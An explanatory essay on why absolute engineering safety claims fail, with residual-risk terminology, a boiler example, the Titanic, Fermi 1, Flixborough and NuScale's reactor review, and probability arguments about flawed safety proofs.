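# Absolute safety claims and residual risk in engineering

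## Hazards, failures and residual risk: the basic terms

An absolute safety claim is a statement that a machine, plant or vehicle cannot fail, or that its design rules out some accident, with no conditions or probability. Residual risk is the risk that remains after designers and operators have taken their protective measures. If some risk always remains, an absolute claim is either false or true only of something narrower than it appears to cover. Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers and regulators in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry, who have worked on this problem for decades.

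### A boiler and its relief valve

A domestic boiler that heats water in a closed steel vessel is enough to explain most of the terms. A burner supplies the heat, a thermostat shuts the burner off at a set temperature, and a spring-loaded relief valve releases water and steam if the pressure gets too high. Several of the definitions below come from the safety glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which wrote them for nuclear plants, but they fit the boiler well enough.

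A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as hot water under pressure in a boiler. The hazard is present whenever the boiler is running, even when nothing goes wrong.

A fault is a defect in a part, such as limescale on the valve's seat or thermostat contacts that have begun to weld together. It may have no effect for years. A failure is the loss of a part's ability to do its job to the required standard. Faults, operating mistakes and botched repairs can all cause failures. The IAEA counts a part as failed from the moment it becomes unable to work, whether or not it is needed then. If limescale seizes the relief valve in March, the valve failed in March, even though the boiler runs normally until November. Backup equipment is especially prone to hidden failures because it is idle nearly all the time.

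A failure mode is a particular way in which a part can fail. The relief valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut, or open at the wrong pressure. Sticking shut is far more dangerous than sticking open because the valve cannot release excess pressure and no water leaks onto the floor to reveal the fault.

An initiating event is the first disturbance in a sequence that could end in an accident. Suppose the thermostat contacts weld together and the burner keeps firing. If the relief valve works, the householder only has to clean up some water and pay for a repair. If the valve has stuck shut, the pressure keeps rising until the vessel bursts. The burst is an accident, which the IAEA defines as an unintended event whose consequences, or potential consequences, are not negligible. The word "potential" makes this definition broader than the everyday meaning. A boiler that nearly burst before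 someone cut off the gas also counts.

Neither failure alone would have burst the vessel. The combination is often very rare, but one cause can produce both failures, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, hard water that leaves scale in the valve may also coat the thermostat's sensor, so that the burner shuts off too late.

### What risk means

Hazards and failures say nothing yet about likelihood. The most influential way of adding it comes from two American risk consultants. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis is the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is then the whole list of these triplets, R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. For the boiler,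 with figures invented for the purpose, the list might look like this:

| What can go wrong | How likely | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve leaks | once in 10 years | damp floor |
| Thermostat sticks on, relief valve opens | about once in 20 years | hot water on the floor, repair bill |
| Thermostat sticks on, relief valve stuck shut | once in 2,000 years | vessel bursts |
| Anything not on the list | ? | ? |

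The figure of 2,000 years is based on the assumptions that the valve is stuck shut on one occasion in a hundred and that the valve and the thermostat fail independently (1/20 × 1/100 = 1/2,000). If scale impairs both, the figure is too high.

Without the likelihoods in the middle column, the table describes only the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, although the risk is great in a rowing boat and small in a liner.

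The last row of the table is a response to a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accident risks. Critics argued that the number of possible scenarios is infinite and any written list is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a category for "other" scenarios. They give it a probability like the rest, using the one piece of evidence that is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened so far. They admit that this looks like a logical trick, but maintain that it is a little more than that. The strength of this evidence depends on the amount of experience. An analyst can learn something about unlisted scenarios from thousands of years of combined operation, but a few years with a new design provide very little evidence about accidents that might happen once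 in ten thousand years.

Risk is also widely defined as probability multiplied by consequence, a shorter definition that the TU Delft textbook *Definition of Risk* gives alongside the list of scenarios. The product is convenient because it reduces risk to one number, but it hides the difference between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. An accident that kills one person every ten years and an accident that kills a thousand people every ten thousand years both come to 0.1 deaths a year. Few people would regard them as the same risk, and Kaplan and Garrick reject the product for this reason. The IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999) defines risk as the product but recommends keeping probabilities and consequences separate in practice, because both can be very uncertain.

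Disagreements over wording have practical effects. In 1997 Kaplan proposed, half seriously, that 50% of the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other 50% from people using different words with the same meaning. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, found the first problem among its own specialists. According to its *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), some analysts count fires and floods inside the plant as "internal events" and others do not. Two plants could therefore report the same figure for internal events after analysing different sets of hazards.

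### Safety and the word "safe"

Standards bodies use "safe" in a weaker sense than ordinary speech, in which a safe thing is one that will do no harm. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), which engineers usually cite as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, publish the guide for committees that draft standards for everything from toys to industrial machinery. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society, so the same boiler could be safe in one decade and unsafe in the next without any change to its parts. The guide's first edition had already defined safety in a similar way, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

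The same guide defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures are in place. It also sets an order for those measures, and designers should begin with inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk through the characteristics of the product itself. In a boiler, for example, a vent pipe open to the air lets pressure escape before it can build up. Where such a design is not reasonably possible or does not reduce the risk enough, designers add protective devices, such as the relief valve. Instructions come last, such as a leaflet telling the householder to have the valve tested every year. ISO/IEC bases this order on experience, which shows that well-designed devices can still fail, people sometimes defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. Some risk remains after all these measures, since even an open vent pipe can freeze in a cold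 winter.

According to ISO/IEC, all products and systems include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. The IAEA's advisers, writing about nuclear plants, say that "safety is never absolute in any endeavour." Kaplan and Garrick express risk as hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never makes it zero.

The fraction is a figure of speech and proves nothing, since safeguards have no unit of measurement. It does show that risk stays above zero as long as there is a hazard in the numerator. A house with no boiler has no risk of a boiler explosion, though its heating may bring other risks. The general statement that risk is never zero is therefore compatible with the statement that a particular hazard is absent, and much of the argument over absolute claims concerns the difference between the two.

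The public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, which the ISO/IEC guide calls a misunderstanding. The word properly means protection from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, so a product can meet that description and still injure someone through a hazard that nobody had identified. The guide therefore advises drafters to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, and to state the objective instead. For example, a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. I think the second example is more instructive, because a laboratory can measure slip resistance.

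### Chance and lack of knowledge

Nobody can say for certain whether a given relief valve will open the next time the pressure rises. Part of the uncertainty is chance variation, which the IAEA calls aleatory uncertainty. Valves from the same production line, in similar houses, stick at different times. The rest is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The manufacturer may not know how quickly the spring corrodes in hard water, or may rely on a calculation that leaves corrosion out. Tests and research can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but only a better valve or better maintenance would reduce the variation among valves.

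Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the number of times valves of a given type are found stuck in 10,000 demands. For them, a probability is a degree of belief. To give such beliefs a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce 632 or less. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is reporting that same degree of confidence, although the race will happen only once.

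Both notions can appear in one sentence. An engineer might be 90% confident that valves of this type stick shut no more than once in 100 demands. "Once in 100" describes the valves, while "90%" describes what the engineer knows about them. Further tests could change the 90% considerably without any change in the valves. Not everyone follows this usage. Engineers call the chance that a protective device does not work when called upon its "probability of failure on demand", although it is a frequency in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

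If probability depends on what a person knows, so does risk. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching inside was not risky. They argue that any attempt to define an "absolute risk" behind such opinions ends with somebody else's perceived risk. Their further claim that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure is open to dispute. Evidence modifies the beliefs a person starts with, and for very rare accidents there may be so little evidence that the starting beliefs largely determine the answer.

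### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators shut it down. Control rods stop the chain reaction, in which splitting atoms cause further atoms to split, but the fragments of atoms that have already split are radioactive, and nobody can stop them from decaying and giving off heat. According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, this heat starts at roughly 7% of the previous power, or 70 megawatts for a reactor that was running at 1,000, and falls to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. La Radioactivité's *The embers of fission* puts the one-hour figure slightly lower, at 1.5%. In a large plant that produces three gigawatts of heat, 1% is still 30 megawatts, as Touran (2011) points out. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel overheats and eventually melts. Core damage means serious damage to the reactor's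 fuel, and melting is its extreme form. In the common water-cooled designs, radioactive material from the fuel has to pass several barriers before it reaches the public: the ceramic fuel pellets, the sealed metal tubes around them, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building.

The terms used for the boiler also apply to a nuclear reactor. The hazards are the radioactive material and the heat it produces. A large leak in the cooling circuit can be the initiating event. According to the European Nuclear Society's *core meltdown*, the core heats up if the emergency cooling system fails at the same time. The leak corresponds to the boiler's stuck thermostat and the failed emergency cooling to its stuck valve, but the heat from the radioactive material cannot be switched off like a burner. Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant if the remaining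 barriers hold. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 they did not hold, and radioactive material escaped from the site. TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* attributes the accident to the failure to cool the reactors.

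## What the claim "this design eliminates the possibility of failure" asserts

A manufacturer who says that a boiler's thermostat contacts cannot weld together is ruling out one failure mode. A laboratory can test this by switching the contacts on and off a million times and then inspecting them. A manufacturer who says that the boiler cannot fail is ruling out failure of the contacts, the relief valve, the seams and the gas joint, rodent damage to the wiring, and anything else that could ever stop the boiler from working. Logicians call this a universal statement because it covers every possible way of failing, so a single burst vessel would refute it. Even a million intact boilers would not prove it, because the next one could still fail.

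Nobody can list every way a design can fail, because the list has no natural end. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the scenarios in a risk analysis are categories. "Pipe break", for example, includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each causing slightly different damage. A designer may have dealt with every break that came to mind and still have missed one in the same category.

### What "cannot" means

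The strength of the claim also depends on the word "cannot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten sentences that all contain some form of "cannot" and are true for quite different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature forbids it. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. Four of the senses matter for safety claims:

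| Kind of impossibility | What makes the claim true | Example | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | the meaning of the words | An empty boiler cannot leak water. | nothing |
| Physical | a law of nature | A heating coil at 80 °C cannot bring water to 90 °C. | a second source of heat, or an error about the law |
| Practical | an obstacle, or a lack of means | The householder cannot turn the dial past 70 °C, because a steel stop blocks it. | somebody with a screwdriver |
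| Evidential | what the speaker knows | The valve cannot be stuck, because the fitter tested it last week. | a new fact about the valve |

People move between these senses without noticing. An engineer may establish that a steel stop blocks the dial, which is a practical obstacle, and a customer may take "cannot overheat" to mean that overheating is physically impossible. The IAEA's definition of "practically eliminated" partly separates the senses, with one branch for event sequences that are physically impossible and another for those that are extremely unlikely.

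A claim that failure is impossible is completely secure only when failure is logically impossible, and this is easy to arrange by definition. A manufacturer can say that a properly maintained boiler cannot burst, and then count every burst boiler as badly maintained. No accident could refute the claim, but a householder can no longer learn anything from it about the boiler in the kitchen.

### The four premises

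To prove that a design eliminates the possibility of failure, an engineer would need something like this argument:

1. The designers have listed every way in which the system can fail.
2. The design removes every item on the list.
3. Each removal holds in the plant as built, and goes on holding throughout its life.
4. Nothing the designers added brings a new way of failing.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. If any of them is false, the system may still never fail, but the argument no longer proves that failure is impossible.

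The first premise faces the same objection as the Reactor Safety Study, that no written list of failures is complete. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category allows for unlisted failures, but it cannot justify an absolute claim, because designers cannot remove a failure they have not identified. Kaplan and Garrick also answer that any alternative to reactors would need a risk analysis with the same gap. That is a reasonable point when comparing power stations, although the gap is probably smaller for a technology with a century of experience. It does not support a designer's claim that one of the stations cannot fail.

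A better defence of the first premise does not rely on the list. If every route to an accident requires the same condition, the designer can prevent that condition and ignore the routes. For example, a hot-water tank can burst in a cloud of steam only if its water is hotter than 100 °C. If no heat source exceeds that temperature, the designer need not consider causes such as welded contacts or mice. But this method deals with one kind of accident at a time, and failures in general share no condition that a designer could prevent.

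The second premise is often false because designers have guarded against a failure without removing it. A relief valve makes a burst less likely, but excess pressure can still develop. Some designs do remove a failure mode, such as those that replace a sealed vessel with an open vent pipe, and so do some reactor designs. The removal must still be shown to be complete, usually by calculation, and calculations contain mistakes. A second team using a different method will catch many of them. Software assessors sometimes go further and estimate a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults, but their estimates also stay below 100%.

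The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* is a good test of the third premise. She collided with a tanker in November 2018, ran aground about ten minutes later and eventually sank. Her designers had assumed that one deck, the Q-deck, would be watertight, but it had many hatches and doors and served as a work deck in port. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021), nobody followed up this assumption once the ship was in service, and there was no adequate system for passing it on to her operators. Standard tests had missed leaks in the deck. When the crew of 137 evacuated, they left open doors and hatches that should have been shut. Stability calculations showed that these openings would have sunk her even without the flooding through her hollow propeller shafts, which may look like the more serious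 design fault.

Designers can answer that a safety property should not depend on people remembering it, as with a bulkhead that has no door to close. Such a bulkhead still needs inspections, because steel corrodes and shipyards cut holes in bulkheads for cables. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority recommended reviewing all the frigates' design assumptions and taking steps to make sure that they hold in operation. This is good practice, but a claim that depends on it is conditional, which means the ship will stay afloat in such a collision as long as inspections continue and find the defects that matter.

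The fourth premise failed at Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes how the builders screwed zirconium plates onto a steel cone beneath the core towards the end of construction. If the coolant stopped flowing and the core melted, the plates were supposed to spread out the molten fuel so it could cool. Two of the plates came loose, probably because the flowing sodium pulled them off their screws, and one ended up against the underside of the core.

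In June 1966 operators noticed that sodium was leaving some fuel assemblies 20 to 25% hotter than expected. By August the excess was 40 to 47%, and they shut the reactor down and moved fuel assemblies around to try to even out the temperatures. On 5 October they raised the power to half its maximum. Nearly 40% of one assembly melted, and about a quarter of another. Later tests and calculations indicated that the plate had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow through the two assemblies. The plates were meant to protect the core if coolant flow was lost completely. After further analysis, engineers concluded that a complete loss of flow was impossible in that reactor, so they left the missing plates off.

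A designer can reply that engineers should repeat the analysis after every addition, with the new part included. Good engineers do this, and it would have caught the loose plate if one of them had asked what would happen when a screw gave way. The reply therefore reduces the fourth premise to the first, applied to a longer list of parts. Removing parts is more promising than adding them because it also removes the ways those parts can fail.

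### The Titanic

The best-known claim of this type, that the Titanic was unsinkable, was originally qualified. In 1911 a trade journal, *The Shipbuilder*, wrote that the captain of the Titanic or her sister ship, the Olympic, could close all the watertight doors from the bridge with an electric switch and so "make the vessel practically unsinkable". The essay *How the Titanic Became 'Unsinkable'* quotes the sentence and traces it to publicity from the ships' owner, the White Star Line, which had called them "designed to be unsinkable" in a 1910 brochure. Passengers dropped these qualifications. One of them, Thomson Beattie, wrote to his mother before sailing that he was coming home in "a new, unsinkable boat." National Geographic gives the adverb as "virtually" and says it "evaporated" over time.

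The builders had a calculation to support the adjective. Edward Wilding, one of their naval architects, explained it to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry in 1912 (*Testimony of Edward Wilding*). Bulkheads divided the hull into compartments, and the builders wanted the ship to float with any two adjoining compartments flooded. They drew a plan for each pair, and in the worst case the top of the bulkheads was still about two and a half feet above the water.

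The plans assumed, for example, that cargo would keep water out of a quarter of the hold space and that water could fill half the space taken up by coal. When counsel asked about a ship fully loaded except in the two compartments with holes in them, Wilding called this "hardly a conceivable case." He said of the calculations as a whole, "We took what we judged to be the most severe case."

In practice the ship was better than her specification. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect* concludes that she would have floated even with all four foremost compartments flooded. This is presumably the source of the figure of four in modern accounts, such as The Jerusalem Post's report on a 2025 computer simulation led from University College London.

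According to both the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry and a simulation, the iceberg opened six of the Titanic's compartments. The leak in the sixth, boiler room No. 5, was no greater than the flow from a deck hose, so it was flooding in the first five that sank the ship. As they filled, the bow sank until water ran over the top of the next bulkhead, filled the compartment behind it and ran over the next. The holes were small but spread along a great length of the hull. In LBC's *Scan reveals Titanic's final hours in ground-breaking discovery*, Simon Benson, a naval architect at Newcastle, compares their size to that of a piece of paper.

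The third premise was largely correct, since the watertight doors closed and had an automatic mechanism to close them if nobody did. The fourth was slightly less accurate. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry thought the ship would probably have floated somewhat longer with the engine and boiler room doors open, because water running aft would have kept the bow slightly higher.

The first premise failed. The builders' list covered flooding in pairs of adjoining compartments, but not a long glancing scrape. Wilding was sure that the ship would have reached port if she had hit the iceberg head-on, although the impact would have crushed 80 or 100 feet of the bow and killed the firemen quartered there. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration*, found the design efficient for "the contingencies which she was intended to meet". The bounded claim, that she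 would float with any two compartments flooded, was still true when she sank.

White Star afterwards gave the Olympic a double steel skin and more bulkheads. In April 1913 the *New York Times* reported her owners' claim that these changes made her unsinkable, this time without a qualifying adverb. She was scrapped in 1935 without having sunk, but this doesn't prove the claim, because a sinkable ship with ordinary luck would also have stayed afloat.

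### When the argument itself may be wrong

The builders' arithmetic was sound, and the ship sank because it did not cover the case that occurred. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give this kind of mistake a general form. They were writing about catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, for which scientists calculate extremely low probabilities. Let *X* be the event that the catastrophe occurs, and *A* the proposition that the scientists' argument is sound. A reader of their report wants to know P(*X*), the probability of the catastrophe. The scientists can supply only P(*X*|*A*), its probability if their argument is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. The two are related by a basic rule of probability, in which ¬*A* means that the argument is unsound:

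P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*) P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*) P(¬*A*)

An absolute claim sets P(*X*|*A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the safety argument *A* is sound, to zero. The total probability P(*X*) then equals the probability that the argument is unsound multiplied by the probability of catastrophe in that case. This is greater than zero unless the argument is certain to be sound or the catastrophe is impossible even if the argument is wrong. Someone can therefore accept every step of a proof that a tank cannot burst and still consistently give a burst some small probability.

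In the paper's example, scientists put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so a reader gives it one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe very unlikely and puts its chance at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens adds about one in a billion, for a total of just over one in a million, roughly a thousand times the scientists' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument rather than a one-in-a-billion event.

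The same two guesses give these results for other starting figures:

| Probability in the scientists' report | Probability after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| one in a thousand | one in a thousand |
| one in a million | about two in a million |
| one in a billion | just over one in a million |
| impossible | one in a million |

A reader who thinks the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong should treat "impossible" and "one in a billion" as almost the same claim. Further calculation by the same method can lower the calculated probability of failure as far as the scientists like, but it will hardly change the reader's overall estimate of the risk.

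The guess of one in a thousand for a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, based on biomedical journals, that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A paper can also contain a serious error without being retracted. They divide the possible errors into inadequate background theory, models that leave out something important, and miscalculations. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on the right dose. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A standard search routine in Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in very large lists.

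One objection to the formula is that if the argument is flawed, the true probability might be lower than the scientists' figure. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but when the figure is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. An absolute claim puts the probability at zero, so doubt about it can only raise the estimated risk.

A critic can also apply this formula to every new argument for safety, since each might be flawed as well. The paper's answer is that further arguments shrink the doubt, though they never remove it. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and at some point the remaining doubt is small enough for the stakes. This calculation holds only if the arguments really are independent. Two teams that rely on the same faulty measurement can both go wrong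 for the same reason, just as hard water can disable both the thermostat and the relief valve.

The least certain number in the formula is P(*X*|¬*A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. If a safety proof contains a mistake, the reader is left with whatever was reasonable to believe without the proof, which for a boiler means the accident record of similar boilers. The mistake does not make the machine dangerous. For something with no record, there is little to go on. *Probing the Improbable* uses the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. Some people feared that this particle accelerator near Geneva might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. At an Oxford conference, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a small number means little when the chance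 of an error in the estimate is much larger. The objection is correct, but it gives no reason to think that the collider was dangerous. Any remaining worry has to be about the physics behind the estimate, and the small size of the estimate cannot settle it.

### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley reached a similar conclusion by considering how people learn from evidence. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he advised never giving an event a probability of 0 unless logic can show it to be false, or 1 unless logic can show it to be true. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken."

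Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, uses the example of a drunk who says he can predict the toss of a coin. An observer who starts out thinking this completely impossible will still think so after any number of correct predictions. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that someone who starts with any doubt would need infinitely strong evidence to reach a probability of zero.

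Suppose one engineer thinks a boiler has a one in a million chance of bursting today, and another thinks it has no chance. A gauge then shows a reading that is a thousand times more likely if the boiler is about to burst than if it is sound. The first engineer's estimate rises to about one in a thousand. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to about one in two, and the engineer leaves the building. The second engineer's estimate stays at zero, so that engineer will conclude that the gauge is faulty.

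Few people are completely rigid in their beliefs, but an absolute safety claim pushes them in that direction. Lawrence Beesley, who survived the Titanic, thought that many passengers refused places in the lifeboats because they believed so strongly that the ship's construction made her unsinkable. They had felt or heard about the collision and could see the crew lowering the boats, but according to Beesley, they kept telling one another that the ship could not sink and that they only had to wait for another ship to take them off.

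### Claims that rest on a law of nature

Some absolute claims are still credible. In a house with no burner, for example, a coil might heat the hot-water tank with 80 °C water from a district heating network. Heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, so the coil cannot heat the tank above 80 °C, and the water will not boil at ordinary pressure. This is true even if the thermostat welds, the relief valve seizes, or the householder changes the dial. The claim also covers failures nobody has listed, because boiling the water would still require a hotter source of heat.

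The claim still assumes that the network keeps its supply at 80 °C and that the coil is the only source of heat in the house. It would no longer hold if an operator raised the supply to 110 °C in a hard winter, or if the next owner fitted an electric immersion heater. In the terms Ord and colleagues use, the theory is about as secure as theories get, but the model of the house is the weak point.

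The claim is also narrow. Water expands by nearly 3% when heated from 20 °C to 80 °C, so a completely full, sealed tank can burst without boiling if the relief valve is stuck shut. Water at 80 °C also scalds skin almost at once. A careful manufacturer would therefore say only that the water cannot boil at ordinary pressure while the supply stays at or below 80 °C and nothing else heats the tank. Even then, Cromwell's rule forbids assigning boiling a probability of zero, because thermodynamics is not a truth of logic. An engineer can safely ignore the chance that the law is wrong, since it is far smaller than the chance that someone has fitted an immersion heater.

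## Removing one failure mode is not removing all failure

Designers use "eliminate" to mean different things. Taking out a household boiler removes a hazard, but fitting the boiler with an open vent pipe removes only one failure mode, because the hot water is still there. Other measures leave the failure possible but change its consequences or how often it happens.

| What the designer does | Example | What can still happen |
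|---|---|---|
| Removes a hazard | Electric heaters replace the boiler | Electrical fires |
| Removes a failure mode | An open vent stops pressure building up | Scalds, gas leaks, a frozen vent |
| Makes a failure harmless | The gas valve closes if the pilot flame goes out | Dirt holds the valve open |
| Makes a failure rarer | A second relief valve backs up the first | Limescale jams both |

Engineers call a part fail-safe if its failure leaves the system in a safe state. In many older boilers a spring pushes the gas valve shut, and an electromagnet powered by the heat of the pilot flame holds it open. If the flame goes out, the magnet loses its current and the spring closes the valve, so the house loses its heating but does not fill with gas.

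A fail-safe design works only if the designer has picked the right safe state. Train brakes usually come on when they lose pressure, because a stopped train is normally safer than a runaway one. In November 2000, a fire on a funicular railway at Kaprun in Austria burned through the hydraulic lines, and the loss of pressure stopped the train inside a tunnel. The fire and smoke killed 155 people.

Passive safety systems work without external power or operator action, but they can still fail. The IAEA grades them by what they need in order to work. A thick wall has no moving parts. A cooling loop driven by rising warm water needs the water to flow, and a relief valve also needs a spring and a disc to move. In the weakest grade, a signal or a battery has to start the process. Even so, a passive system has fewer ways to fail than a pump powered by a diesel generator.

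### What you don't have, can't leak

The chemical industry turned the idea of removing hazards into a method after an explosion at Flixborough in England. The plant made a raw material for nylon by passing air through hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, in a row of six reactors. In spring 1974, staff found a crack in the fifth reactor, removed the reactor, and joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. On 1 June the pipe gave way. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

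The obvious lesson concerned the pipe, whose poor engineering Murphy and Ackroyd identify as the principal cause in *Flixborough 50 Years On*. They add that the consequences would have been much less severe if the plant had held less flammable liquid, if the liquid had not been above its normal boiling point, or if the control room had been further away. The temperature mattered because only pressure kept the cyclohexane liquid. When the pressure dropped, much of the cyclohexane vaporised at once and mixed with the air.

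According to CEP (2012), the magazine of the American chemical engineers' institute, Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture in 1977 entitled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published as an article the following year. It advised engineers to eliminate hazards where feasible rather than rely on safety systems and procedures to manage them. At Flixborough, only a few per cent of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass through the plant, and the rest was recycled. A more efficient reaction would have needed far less cyclohexane, so even a badly made pipe would have caused a smaller leak. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, engineers already understood the importance of inventory and operating conditions, but had no concept that brought them together.

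Engineers now group the methods under four headings, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists as substitution, simplification, moderation and minimization. Its examples include a village built on high ground, which needs no dikes, and Alfred Nobel's dynamite, in which an inert material absorbs the nitroglycerine. Dynamite is a good illustration of moderation because it is less likely than liquid nitroglycerine to explode when dropped but is still obviously dangerous.

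The case for minimization became much stronger in 1984, when methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid, escaped from a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the liquid only as an intermediate, to be turned into another chemical. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* calls the storage "convenient but nonessential." If the plant had used the liquid as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Within a year, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates.

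A chemical plant without a storage tank can still have a few kilograms of poison in a pipe, which is enough to kill a fitter. It also has to stop whenever the next stage stops, and chemical plants have a disproportionate share of their accidents while starting up and shutting down. Kletz's slogan is certainly true when a substance is absent altogether, but most plants need some hazardous material. Engineers therefore generally prefer the term "inherently safer" to "inherently safe". NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, says that making a refinery or chemical plant inherently safe may not be possible, but that engineers can often make one inherently safer.

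### Reactors without large coolant pipes

Nuclear designers have applied the same reasoning to pipes. In an ordinary pressurised-water reactor, pipes about 70 centimetres wide carry hot water from the reactor vessel to separate steam generators and back. If one broke completely, most of the water would blow out of the vessel in well under a minute. Designers have therefore used a large pipe break as one of the standard accidents for testing emergency cooling.

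Integral reactors put the steam generators inside the reactor vessel. A consortium led by Westinghouse developed one such design, IRIS, in the 2000s, but nobody built it. NuScale, an American company, took a smaller design through licensing. The NRC's *Reactor*, a chapter of its safety evaluation, describes a core, a pressurizer and two steam generators in a single vessel, which sits inside a compact steel containment. A large coolant pipe cannot break in either design because neither has one. This claim is about as secure as an engineering claim can be, and it does not depend on a valve opening or an operator acting.

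Smaller pipes still pass through the vessel wall, because operators have to add and remove water. Valves can open at the wrong moment, and the thin metal tubes of the steam generators can leak. The reactor also produces as much decay heat as any other reactor of the same power, which NuScale's design removes passively. If the normal cooling fails, valves let steam out of the reactor vessel into the containment, which stands in a pool. The steam condenses on the cold steel, and the water runs back into the vessel through other valves. According to the NRC, the passive systems in NuScale's later design can work for 72 hours without electric power or operator intervention.

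This cooling process protects the fuel from decay heat, but it turned out to create the risk of a different accident. Operators dissolve boron in the reactor water to absorb neutrons and limit the chain reaction. When the water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into almost pure water. Over many hours, this water can collect in the downcomer, the outer channel through which water returns to the core. If a large amount of it then enters the core at once, the chain reaction could restart.

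NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016. On 27 February 2020, after meetings at which the NRC's independent advisory committee had noted a problem with the boron analysis, NuScale recorded its own account of what had gone wrong. The NRC describes this in its reply to a formal internal objection. According to the objection, NuScale had still not evaluated some ways the water could become diluted, because boron dilution had appeared late in the company's use of a standard procedure for listing and ranking the physical processes that matter in an accident.

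The advisory committee nevertheless recommended certification in 2020. The NRC's *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* lists several "potentially risk-significant" items as incomplete, including a way for operators to recover from boron dilution without setting off the chain reaction, and proof that the emergency cooling valves work. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the NRC's staff agreed with the recommendation and acknowledged the committee's request to review these items later.

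A separate question was whether surges in flow could damage the steam generator tubes. In most pressurised-water reactors, the reactor water flows inside these tubes, but in NuScale's it flows around them, and the water for the turbine boils inside. Boiling in many parallel tubes can make the flow surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), which took effect on 21 February 2023, left the tubes' strength and leak-tightness unresolved, along with two other matters, so any company that wanted to build the reactor would have to address them.

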